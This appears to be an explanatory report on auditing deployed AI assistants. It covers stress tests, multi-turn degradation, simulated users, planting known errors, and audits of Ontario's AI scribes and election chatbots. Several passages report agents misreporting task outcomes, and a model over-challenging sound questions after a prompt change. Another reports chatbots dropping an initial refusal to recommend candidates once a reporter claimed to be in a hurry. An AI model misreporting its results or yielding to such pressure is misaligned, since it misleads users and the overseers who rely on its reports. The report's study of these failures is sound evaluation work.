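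Deciding which failures share a mechanism takes some judgement. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) groups two failures together if the same concrete remedy would detect or prevent both. The groups can be very small. *ProbeAgent* (2026) ran an automated search in 347 simulated environments and sorted 961 of the failures it found. A broad category, incomplete work, contained 264 of them, but a finer analysis spread those across 163 groups, and the largest group overall had 11 members. Repairing one narrow group at a time would take an operator a long time.

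Training a model on the failures that probing finds can help. *ProbeLLM* (2026) generated test cases for less than $0.10 each, and training on 150 to 200 failures improved two models on similarly difficult questions without making them worse in general. Training on more failures brought smaller gains and eventually a slight decline, possibly because the extra cases were too alike. An auditor should keep some probes of the same kind out of training to test whether a repair generalises.

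After a repair, the auditor should also repeat the ordinary questions, because the repair can do more harm than the original weakness, and repeating only the false-premise probes would not reveal that harm. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested the effect of telling models to challenge false premises. With that instruction, a small Llama model contested 74% of false premises, but also 57% of sound questions. It told one person, for instance, that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. If 5% of the tax assistant's questions had a false premise and it reacted the same way, it would correctly challenge 3,700 questions a week and wrongly challenge about 54,000.

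## How do stress tests measure whether good performance holds up?

A stress test measures how an assistant's quality changes as an auditor makes conditions harder or varies them in a controlled way. The simplest kind changes something that shouldn't affect the correct answer, such as the spelling of a question, and counts how often the answer changes. The auditor fixes these changes in advance, unlike in a search for worst cases. Pan and colleagues' software, for example, rewrote each exam question until the model failed. If it had instead made one random change to each question, the share of answers that changed would have measured how brittle the model was to such changes.

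The auditor should count both the answers that become wrong and the answers that become right. Suppose the tax assistant gets 376 of 400 held-out questions right, and 368 right after the auditor adds two spelling mistakes to each question. Accuracy has fallen by only two percentage points. But 8 correct answers may have become wrong, or 28 may have become wrong while 20 wrong ones became correct. In the second case, 12% of the answers switched between right and wrong, so the assistant is much less stable than the two-point drop suggests.

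Some answers will change even if the question doesn't, because language models generate text partly at random. The auditor therefore also needs to ask the original questions twice. If 5% of verdicts change with identical wording and 12% change with the spelling mistakes, the mistakes account for roughly seven percentage points.

### Asking the same question again

Suppose two assistants both answer 90% of questions correctly on average. Assistant A always fails the same tenth of questions, while assistant B has a 10% chance of failing any question each time. An auditor asks every question five times:

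| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 90% | 90% |
| Correct on all five tries | 90% | 59% |
| Wrong on all five tries | 10% | 0.001% |
| Two tries give different verdicts | 0% | 18% |

The 59% is 0.9⁵. In general, if pᵢ is the chance of answering question i correctly, the share of questions answered correctly on all k tries is the average of pᵢᵏ. For an assistant that averages 90%, the share correct on all five tries must lie between 59% and 90%.

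An average rating hides A's failures more than B's. When B gives someone a wrong answer, asking again produces a correct one nine times in ten, so the person may notice the contradiction. A repeats its wrong answer, which looks like confirmation. Everyone else gets correct answers from A and has nothing to report. The failures are therefore hidden from both the people they harm and the operator, who sees only the average. On a test of consistency alone, A would look better than B.

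*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests whether models answer consistently across repeated tries and similar questions. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photo have no steam rising from them, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, so they fell short on an average of about 19 groups. They scored 100% on a lenient measure that credits occasional success, which suggests that they mostly had the ability but didn't use it reliably.

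The exam exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions, because each group began with a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a text-only tax assistant wouldn't face those questions. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models improved significantly over six months.

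A steady average score is weak evidence that a model answers consistently. *CIVI* (2026), a test of civic-information questions, ran each model three times on the same 410 questions. A model's best and worst runs differed by only 2.2 percentage points on average. But if answers vary independently, an auditor would expect a gap that size even if about one answer in seven switched between right and wrong from run to run.

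### Rewording and irrelevant detail

Rewording alone now does fairly little harm, at least in English and on tasks with clear answers. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues broke instructions into small pieces and gave them to 15 models as a bulleted list. The models kept 95% of their original performance on average, though three smaller ones kept roughly 86% to 92%.

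Irrelevant detail can lower a model's accuracy. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a suggestion to a task and then withdrew it in the same message. In one example, a buyer wants the price of four bags, considers two, and goes back to four. The withdrawn suggestion doesn't change the correct answer, but average accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.2%.

Most of that drop came from two small models. Across the four kinds of task, Llama 3.1 8B lost about 20 percentage points and Qwen3-8B about 19, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost about 2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash about 1. GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 6, so the problem hasn't gone away in newer models.

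This could matter for tax questions. A parent earning £101,000 might ask about childcare support, suggest paying £6,000 into a pension, and then say to ignore that idea. An assistant that still counted the contribution might wrongly tell them they qualify. To test for this, an auditor can add a withdrawn suggestion to each held-out question and see whether the answer changes.

### Conversations with many turns

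Held-out checks usually put the whole question in one message, but real users often reveal the facts gradually. Laban and colleagues compared the two formats on six kinds of task, including maths problems, database queries and summaries. In the gradual format, a language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. The researchers ran every combination of model, instruction and format ten times, producing more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

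When the instruction was split across messages, average performance fell by 39% compared with giving it all at once. The models' best runs got only about 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting the instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem.

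Laban and colleagues attribute much of this to models answering too early. A model fills in missing facts with assumptions, then relies too heavily on its first answer after the user supplies the real ones. If a parent begins with "Can I get help with childcare costs?", the tax assistant might assume an ordinary income and recommend tax-free childcare. When the parent mentions a £101,000 salary two messages later, the assistant may adjust the details without withdrawing the recommendation.

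Making the model's word choice less random didn't solve the problem, because a small early difference still sent the conversation in another direction. Repeating all the earlier facts in every message recovered some of the lost performance. The researchers advise users to start a new conversation with everything in one message, but users who haven't noticed an error have no reason to do so.

The models in that study are now old. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards and found an average drop of 33%. Results improved most on Python programming, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

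Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in September 2026. Across eight models, average accuracy fell from 91.7% with a single message to 55.4% when they spread the task over several. Two of the newer models held up well only on code:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, several messages | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, several messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96% | 93% | 97% | 88% |
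| Maths | 95% | 77% | 95% | 65% |
| Database queries | 94% | 43% | 94% | 42% |
| Requests to other software | 87% | 41% | 95% | 51% |

Seven of the eight models, including the small Qwen3-8B, scored between 36% and 43% on the database tasks. Such different models would be unlikely to lose track of the task equally often, so how these tasks were split or scored may account for part of the drop. The better results on code are more convincing, since the same models did far better there on the same kind of test.

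Harmless conversation also lowered accuracy. Two clarifying questions that changed nothing lowered it by another 4.4 percentage points, and a suggestion that the user made and then rejected lowered it by 8.1. Accuracy tended to fall further as the researchers added more of either.

An assistant's own earlier replies may be part of the reason a conversation goes badly. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed conversations after replacing all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and scores rose by an average of 2.7 points out of 100. It then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the final result. The 64% figure somewhat overstates the effect, because the study tried about six replacements per conversation and a rerun of a bad conversation can improve by chance.

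Single-message scores don't reliably predict which model will do best in a long conversation. *UserSWE* (2026) tested coding agents with simulated users over several turns. Among the four leading agents, GPT-6 Astra had solved the fewest tasks after three turns but the most after eight. An operator who chooses a model based on a single-message test could choose the wrong one for its users.

Developers can probably reduce the problem through training. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to respond to a gradually revealed task as they would to the complete instruction, after which the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead added a program that rewrites the user's messages as one explicit instruction, which also reduced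 the loss significantly. Both results support the view that models have the ability but fail to use it in conversation. An auditor still has to test the finished product, since neither result shows that a particular operator has adopted such a fix.

### Language and dialect

Comparing error rates between groups of real users can mislead, because the groups may ask about different things. In the invented example, the tax assistant wrongly answers half of the questions written in halting English. Some of those questions may also be harder, perhaps because recent immigrants ask more about residency rules. To isolate the effect of language, an auditor can ask the assistant the same questions in both fluent and halting English.

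If language explained the whole gap, 40 pairs of questions would be enough to show it. The assistant would answer about 38 correctly in fluent English and about 20 in halting English, a difference that chance could hardly explain. A much smaller gap in the paired test would suggest that the topics, or missing facts, caused much of the gap in real use.

The same method works for dialects and other languages, but the auditor has to check that the meaning stays the same. A translator might make a question easier by clarifying an ambiguous sentence, or change it by mistranslating a benefit's name. Ideally, a second bilingual specialist would compare the two versions without seeing the assistant's answers. The auditor should also use phrases that speakers actually write, since a language model asked to imitate a dialect may produce a caricature.

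### The same task from different people

People also differ in what they mention, how much detail they want and which decisions they keep for themselves. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, tested how well AI agents that operate a web browser cope with this. They took 74 tasks, such as sending an email or booking a stay, and had a language model play 44 invented users. Each user rewrote the instruction in their own words. The agent saw that request and could ask up to five questions, but it never saw the original instruction. Averaged over nine models, the results were:

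| Who made the request | Task completion | Simulated user's satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular (original instruction) | 68.9% | 4.04 |
| Experts | 50.4% | 3.59 |
| Practical users with a deadline | 44.5% | 3.33 |
| Young adults | 41.4% | 3.42 |
| Older adults | 40.2% | 3.10 |

Completion averaged 44.1% for the four groups, 36% lower than for the original instructions. Every model's completion rate fell by between 28% and 45%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the second-highest score on the original instructions but ranked seventh with older adults, so an operator relying on a single average could choose a model that works poorly for them.

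The rewritten requests sometimes asked for something different, so this isn't a pure test of invariance. In 11% of the cases where an agent scored lower than on the original instruction, it stopped early because the user wanted a draft or a chance to review. In another 17%, it lost points only on requirements the user never mentioned. But in 60%, the agent acted on what the user asked for and still got something wrong.

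Showing GPT-6 Astra the user's profile didn't recover the loss. Requiring it to ask a question before acting didn't help either, with completion at 42.1% under the rule and 43.4% without it. In the main experiment, only 24% of the agents' questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out.

The simulated users also missed many failures. When an agent failed a task that involved taking an action, such as sending a message, the simulated users judged the task done 56% of the time. This fell to 27% after they saw what had changed on the website. Some of the original judgments were reasonable, since the user had asked the agent to stop before the final step.

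Li and colleagues separated those requested stops from the other failures in a smaller group of 343. In the remaining 205, users judged the task done 55% of the time when the agent misreported the outcome and 41% of the time when its report was accurate. They also rated the misreported failures higher, at 3.47 compared with 3.13. These results don't prove that misreporting caused the differences, because agents may have misreported on tasks that were harder to check.

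### Changed tools and source documents

An assistant that looks up guidance before answering can fail because its search returned the wrong page. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that splitting a question over several messages changed which documents the search returned, even though the meaning was the same. Access to documents improved the answers overall, but every search method did worse on split questions. Methods that did equally well on complete questions differed in how much worse they did on split ones. For one keyword-based method, searching with only the user's latest message reduced the drop from 6.5 to 3.6 points.

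For the tax assistant, an auditor could run the same questions with the guidance pages in a different order, with an outdated page added, or with an irrelevant page among the results. None of these changes should alter the answer. If the auditor removes the only page that contains the rule, or makes the search tool return an error, the assistant should instead say that it couldn't find the guidance. Counting this as a failure of consistency would penalise the assistant for being honest.

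The grader needs to see the same documents and tool results as the assistant. In *ToolTurns* (2026), models scored 2 to 16 percentage points higher on the first request of a conversation than on the second follow-up. But the AI judge couldn't see earlier tool results, so it may have marked down answers that correctly reused them. Nobody has established how much of the difference this explains.

### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

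Most of these conversation tests use simulated users because recruiting thousands of people would be slow and expensive. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of simulated user with 1,000 real conversations on the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-4o-mini wrote 418 when told only to act as a human user, and GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 when given a detailed character to play.

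Simulated users also tended to make fewer language errors, reveal more about their circumstances and give more positive feedback. This makes an assistant's job easier, so Liu and colleagues warn that such tests may overestimate its performance. A model trained on real users' messages made errors about as often as real users did, but it wrote only 90 words per conversation, so it may leave out facts that a real person would give.

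Laban and colleagues likewise think their test underestimates how often models get lost in real conversations. That is plausible, since their simulated users never change their minds or misunderstand a term. But the simulated users also reveal facts in unusually small pieces and never abandon a bad conversation to start a new one, as some real users do. These differences could make the test overestimate the problem, so the direction of the error is less certain than the researchers suggest.

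PersonaCUABench's instructions allowed simulated users to leave things unsaid, which makes the test harsher. On average, a user's messages clearly expressed only about 15% of the profile features that the researchers checked, and almost never mentioned accessibility needs. The 40.2% completion rate for older adults is therefore weak evidence about how the agents would serve real older people, particularly those with poor eyesight.

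The satisfaction ratings are even less reliable. Two people rated a subset of the same results and gave the same score as the simulated user only about 37% of the time, although they were within one point almost 80% of the time. An auditor of the tax assistant could check the simulated users by asking 30 real claimants to attempt the same tasks. If the claimants gave fewer facts in their opening messages, the auditor could remove some facts from the simulated messages and rerun the test.

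## Which signals other than ratings reveal unreported failures?

People who never rate an answer still leave traces of how well it worked. They may rephrase the question, call a helpline the next day or have a claim refused months later. An auditor can look for these traces among all real users without having to simulate any, but nearly every trace has more than one explanation.

### What users do in the conversation

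| What the user does | If the answer failed | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the question | The answer missed the point | The user thought of a better question |
| Leaves | The user gave up | The user got what they needed |
| Corrects the assistant | The answer was wrong | The user is mistaken |
| Edits the output | The user is fixing an error | The user prefers a different tone |
| Discards the output | It was useless | The user no longer needs it |

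Leaving is the hardest of these signals to interpret. *TRACE* (2026), a system for diagnosing failed conversations with AI agents, weights an abrupt end to a session the same as a thumbs-down. That may be reasonable when an agent is halfway through a task, but most people leave a tax assistant because they have their answer, and 4,800 of the 6,000 people who get a wrong answer each week don't know it's wrong.

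Corrections contain more information than ratings. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used a language model to find negative reactions in real conversations, such as corrections and repeated requests. A second model classified only 47.9% of them as applying to everyone who asked the same question, and the rest as personal, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan.

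User reactions that apply to everyone can expose problems that AI judges miss. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise answers with and without the user's remark, then selected cases where only the revision that used the remark fixed the problem. An AI judge preferred that revision just 34% to 54% of the time. In real conversations, a separate automated check determined which revisions had fixed the problem. Its results agreed only weakly with human judgments, so those classifications are uncertain. The check was much more reliable on deliberately corrupted answers, where the judge still preferred the better model's repaired answer only 54.6% of the time. Auditors who rely on an AI judge should therefore also read some conversations in which users corrected the assistant.

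Professionals who edit AI drafts leave a more detailed record. Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients often measure edit distance, or how much the text changes before it is sent. But edit distance is a poor measure of how serious a draft's errors were. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, the drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, so many edits probably just shorten them. A serious correction can also be very small, since changing a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg removes only one character.

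Discarded drafts are an ambiguous sign of failure too. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 healthcare professionals used only 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies, but the software wrote one for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

### Detecting dissatisfaction from users' words

In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can detect dissatisfaction from the user's next message. They used 107 English conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such a reply.

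The researchers scored each detector by its AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged messages that followed a dissatisfying reply, and recall is the share of all such messages that the detector flags. A stricter detector usually has higher precision but lower recall. The AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect detector scores 100% and random flagging scores about 17.8%.

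The best detector that used only the user's message scored 33.1%, about 15 points above chance. The same type of detector scored 32.0% using only the assistant's reply, so the user's words added very little. They were more helpful to GPT-5.1, which scored 25.9% from the user's message and 20.3% from the reply.

Some methods improved when they compared a user's message with the previous one. In one such pair, the user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop and then wrote only "SHORTER". The comparison raised one method's score from 20.0% to 32.8%. The benefit largely disappeared in Polish, Spanish and Japanese, though those samples had only 6 to 26 conversations each.

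Users can also be dissatisfied with correct answers. "SHORTER" is a complaint about length, and the bio may have been accurate. Suppose an operator used a detector like this on the tax assistant. Its users reject 20% of wrong answers and 3% of correct ones, so they are dissatisfied with only about 4% of answers overall. Because dissatisfaction is much rarer here than in Saito and colleagues' data, a detector with 33% precision on their data would have a precision of about 9% on the tax assistant. The auditor would expect about 7 of 100 flagged answers to be wrong, compared with 6 of 100 chosen at random.

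### Predicting the missing ratings

In *From Metrics to Meaning*, Zhao, Patterson and colleagues at Amazon studied a company chatbot whose users rated fewer than 5% of answers. They trained a model to predict the missing ratings from six automated scores for qualities such as keeping to sources and covering the whole question. They then used the predictions to estimate how an update had affected satisfaction across all answers.

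The actual ratings indicated an improvement of 0.164 after the update, while the predictions indicated a decline of 0.059. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the people who left ratings were unrepresentative. That is plausible, but the estimated improvement came from only 134 ratings after statistical adjustment. In the raw totals, the thumbs-up share fell slightly, from 17% of ratings in February to 15% in March. The number of questions also more than quadrupled between the two months, so the users or their questions may have changed along with the model.

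Predicted ratings miss the same hidden errors as actual user ratings, so the quality scores may be more useful to an auditor. After the update, answers followed their sources less closely, which is worth investigating regardless of what users thought of the answers.

### What happens later

Some errors appear only when someone acts on the answer. For the tax assistant, the signs might be a second question on the same subject weeks later, a call to the helpline, a refused claim or a decision reversed on appeal. For a coding assistant, a sign might be that a colleague removes the code within a month. People's judgements can change a lot once they know the outcome, as they did in the experiment with hindsight ratings of shopping assistants.

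Outcomes are easier to use for comparing two versions than for finding individual errors. Suppose 5% of people who get a correct answer ring the helpline within a month, compared with 15% of those who get a wrong one. If 6% of answers are wrong, 5.6% of users ring, and most of them had a correct answer. If the error rate doubles, 6.2% ring. An operator who randomly assigns users to the old or new version would need about 24,000 people on each for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The tax assistant could reach that number within a week, but the operator would then have to wait a month for the calls. The comparison would also be misleading if the new version recommended the helpline more often.

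Outcomes also reveal some errors more readily than others. If the assistant wrongly tells a parent that they qualify for childcare support, the refused claim leaves a record, but a parent wrongly told that they don't qualify never applies, so there is no claim to reveal the error. An operator who tried to reduce refused claims could therefore end up with an assistant that discourages eligible people from applying. Matching conversations to tax records also raises privacy questions.

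### When users misjudge the outcome

Asking users later how things turned out doesn't always help, because they may have nothing to compare the result with. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a clear case of this in a trial described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and for nearly every task a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools.

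The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The researchers calculated this from times the programmers had reported themselves. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so without the random assignment the programmers had no good way to tell how AI had affected their speed.

The slowdown finding is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. For ten programmers who took part in both trials, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced working time by 18%, with a 95% interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For 47 new participants, the estimate was a 4% reduction, and its 95% interval also included no effect.

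METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks likely to benefit most from AI, much as ratings miss users who don't respond.

The second trial doesn't show that programmers now judge their speed accurately. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent believed AI had made them three times as fast. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work. Their caution may have been justified, or they may have put too much weight on an old result.

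The choice of outcome also matters. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which AI tools had a much larger effect on how much code developers wrote than on how much new software they released.

METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants worked on the same task with one of two randomly assigned models. Those with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6. An auditor could compare two versions of the tax assistant the same way, by giving volunteers the same invented case and checking what they would claim.

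### Planting errors to see who notices

A more direct way to measure the noticing rate, d, is to plant known errors and count how many of them people catch. Airport security has long done this with the staff who read X-rays of luggage. Real weapons are too rare to show how well a screener detects them, so software adds a fake image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. The software records whether the screener reacts, then reveals that the image was a test.

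Researchers have run similar experiments with AI output:

- Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people prepared answers to everyday problems, such as choosing a flat. Two of each person's three answers broke a requirement stated on the screen.
- Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes an experiment by Tiffany Li and colleagues with 177 people learning statistics. They had a textbook and search engines to check the chatbot's answers, and a small bonus for reporting problems.
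- PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a test in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of them with errors.
- *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. In the main set, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong.

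| Who looked for the errors | Result |
|---|---|
| Online participants | Named 30% to 38% of errors |
| Statistics learners | Reported about 15% of errors |
| Doctors reviewing drafts | 5 to 7 of the 20 dealt with each error adequately |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly despite a wrong suggestion |
| Very experienced radiologists | Rated 45.5% correctly despite a wrong suggestion |

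The radiologists provide some of the best evidence that expertise helps people resist wrong advice, since novices and experts read the same images. But expertise doesn't help enough. When the suggestion was right, even the inexperienced group rated about 80% correctly. The doctors who reviewed drafts were similarly overconfident. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 75% of them found the drafts safe, yet they submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty ones unedited.

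How often people notice errors depends on the kind of error. In a pilot by Zheng and colleagues, 6 of 21 people identified a broken requirement, but only one identified a factual error that contradicted the linked source. The rate also depends on how researchers define noticing. In the main experiment, participants named 30% to 38% of the errors while reviewing the answers, but when the researchers later showed them each error, they said they had noticed 40% to 50%. Some may have overstated what they had noticed.

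A feature that users like can also reduce their scrutiny. In Zheng and colleagues' study, half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. They were more satisfied with the assistant than the other half, but they also accepted more of its faulty answers unchanged (52% versus 39%).

### From the noticing rate to the error rate

Once an auditor knows d, they can estimate the error rate, e, from the failures that users do notice:

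e = share of answers with a noticed failure / d

Suppose volunteers read 200 of the tax assistant's answers, each with one planted error, and catch 40 of the errors. The detection rate, d, is then 20%. If real users notice failures in 1.2% of answers, the actual failure rate, e, is 1.2% / 20%, or 6%. With only 200 planted errors, d could plausibly be anywhere from 14.5% to 25.5%, which puts e between about 4.7% and 8.3%.

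That range treats the 1.2% as exact, but the auditor might get it by having a specialist check a week's 80 thumbs-down and confirm 24 errors among the 2,000 rated answers. Chance affects that count too, and allowing for it widens the range to roughly 3.7% to 9.7%. If people who notice an error are five times as likely to leave a rating, the result is far worse, because confirmed errors then make up 5.7% of rated answers and the formula gives an error rate of 29%. Having the volunteers judge many ordinary answers as well would be safer, because both figures would then come from the same people answering the same question.

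The bigger uncertainty is whether planted errors are as easy to notice as real ones. If real errors are half as noticeable, d is 10% and e is 12%. Planted errors are often false statements, whereas a real answer may leave out the income limit. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, explains that omissions can be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is missing. Real errors could also be easier to notice than planted ones, since a volunteer with nothing at stake may read less carefully than a parent whose money depends on the answer.

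The noticing rate can also differ between groups. In Li's experiment, people who weren't native English speakers were less likely to report errors. Suppose the tax assistant gets half the questions in halting English wrong, and those users notice one error in fifty. They would notice errors in 1% of the answers they receive. Dividing that by the general noticing rate of 20% would give an estimated error rate of 5%, when the true rate is 50%.

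An auditor who can afford to have specialists check 400 random answers should estimate the error rate, e, from those checks, which require no assumption about what users notice. The wrong answers they find are also better test material than invented errors, which may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. Showing these answers to volunteers would measure d, how often users notice an error and can protect themselves from it. The operator could then use d to estimate e between audits, at least until an update changes the kinds of errors the assistant makes.

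### Consent and safety

Nobody should plant errors in a live assistant that gives real people tax advice, because a misled claimant could lose money. In Li's experiment, learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who didn't.

The auditor can instead recruit volunteers and give them invented cases, so that nobody acts on a wrong answer. Volunteers who expect errors will probably look harder for them, which would make d too high. Zheng and colleagues told participants to check the answers against the stated requirements but never mentioned errors. An ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers explained both planted errors to each participant at the end. An auditor could also ask volunteers beforehand to agree to learn the full purpose only afterwards.

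Planting errors in live work is easier to defend when trained staff review every draft before it reaches anyone. If a benefits officer approves a draft with a planted error, the software can block the message and immediately reveal the test, as airport screening software does for screeners. Staff should know in advance that these tests happen, and the operator must be certain the block works.

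## What have independent audits of deployed systems found?

Outside auditors have recently found serious errors in AI note-takers for doctors, chatbots that answer questions about voting, and assistants that summarise the news. They examined outputs from tests rather than ordinary use, so no user had rated those outputs and nobody can directly compare the errors with what users thought. GOV.UK Chat's operator, by contrast, has published both satisfaction and accuracy figures.

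### AI note-takers in Ontario

An AI scribe records a conversation between a doctor and a patient and turns it into a structured note for the patient's record. In April 2025, the Canadian province of Ontario began an arrangement that lets doctors and other health workers buy scribes from 20 approved vendors. Before approving them, the province's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then checked the scribes' notes.

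The audit, the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), did not repeat these tests. Its staff reviewed the evaluators' comments and what Supply Ontario had done with them. Every approved vendor had made at least one kind of error:

| Error | Vendors, out of 20 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 9 | "No masses found", which nobody had discussed |
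| Incorrect information | 12 | A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed |
| Missing mental-health details in at least one note | 17 | Key details of the patient's condition left out |

Six vendors left mental-health details out of both their notes and 11 left them out of one, so 23 of the 40 notes had this fault. However, all 40 notes were about the same two conversations. If one patient described their symptoms in an unusual way, most scribes might have failed on that recording whatever their usual error rate. Two notes are also far too few to judge a single vendor. Even a scribe that got both right could have a true error rate as high as 78%, at 95% confidence.

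The tests may also have made the scribes look more accurate than they are, because the vendors produced the notes on their own and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them. A vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best note. If a scribe makes errors in 60% of its notes and its attempts are independent, three attempts will all contain errors only 22% of the time. The Auditor General found no evidence that anyone did this, but recommended live demonstrations in future.

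The more damaging finding is that the errors the evaluators noticed counted for little in the scoring. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points, about 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159. Vendors needed 371 points to pass, with no minimum for accuracy. The average approved vendor scored 405, including 12 for accuracy, and would have passed without those 12. An auditor who asked only whether the scribes had been tested would have missed the low weight given to accuracy.

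Supply Ontario also asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias, but didn't ask for test results. The procurement therefore provided no evidence on whether the scribes make more mistakes when a patient has an unfamiliar accent.

Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, bias and security more weight, arguing that the existing weights were appropriate. It agreed to set minimum scores in future, require bias test results and consider live demonstrations. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, the Auditor General's office checks progress on its recommendations after two and five years.

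Stephen Crawford, the responsible minister, replied that medical practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision (105.9 The Region, *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, 2026). OntarioMD tells doctors in its guidelines to review the notes, but the scribes weren't required to make doctors confirm that they had. Review is also an imperfect safeguard. In the earlier test with planted errors, primary care doctors often submitted faulty AI-drafted replies unedited. A doctor who has just seen the patient should be more likely to catch an error such as a wrong drug, but may not notice that a remark about the patient's mood is missing.

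The tests took place before April 2025, more than a year before the audit was published, and the products may well have improved since. The audit describes possible harm to patients but doesn't identify anyone harmed by a faulty note. The auditors didn't examine notes from real consultations, so they had little chance of finding such a case.

The Auditor General published no satisfaction scores from doctors. High scores would be unsurprising, because Ontario's doctors have long asked for help with paperwork, according to the radio station CJME, and an AI scribe saves them typing even when its notes are incomplete.

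### Voting information before the US midterms

Working for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on real voters' questions before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 13.9% of the October answers about how, when and where to vote were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or skipping a required step. Claude, for instance, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

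Error rates varied widely around the average, so a voter's risk depended heavily on which chatbot they used. On voting questions, Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. If each of the seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%.

Anthropic objected that IFPG did part of its testing through an API, a connection meant for software, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said it had found Claude's answers through the API and the website comparable, but that comparison was internal. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes one safeguard, a banner that directs users to TurboVote, a voting information service. A banner would give the Michigan voter a way to find the correct deadline, but it wouldn't correct the answer. Microsoft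 said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions.

NPR also ran a small adversarial test. Its reporters posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter and asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five refused at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked for a quick list, Meta AI, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT gave one to the liberal and the conservative but not to the independent, while Gemini still gave no list to any of the three.

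OpenAI replied that the test deliberately sought a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). This is a fair objection to any claim about how often this happens, but plenty of voters might tell a chatbot they are in a hurry without meaning to test it.

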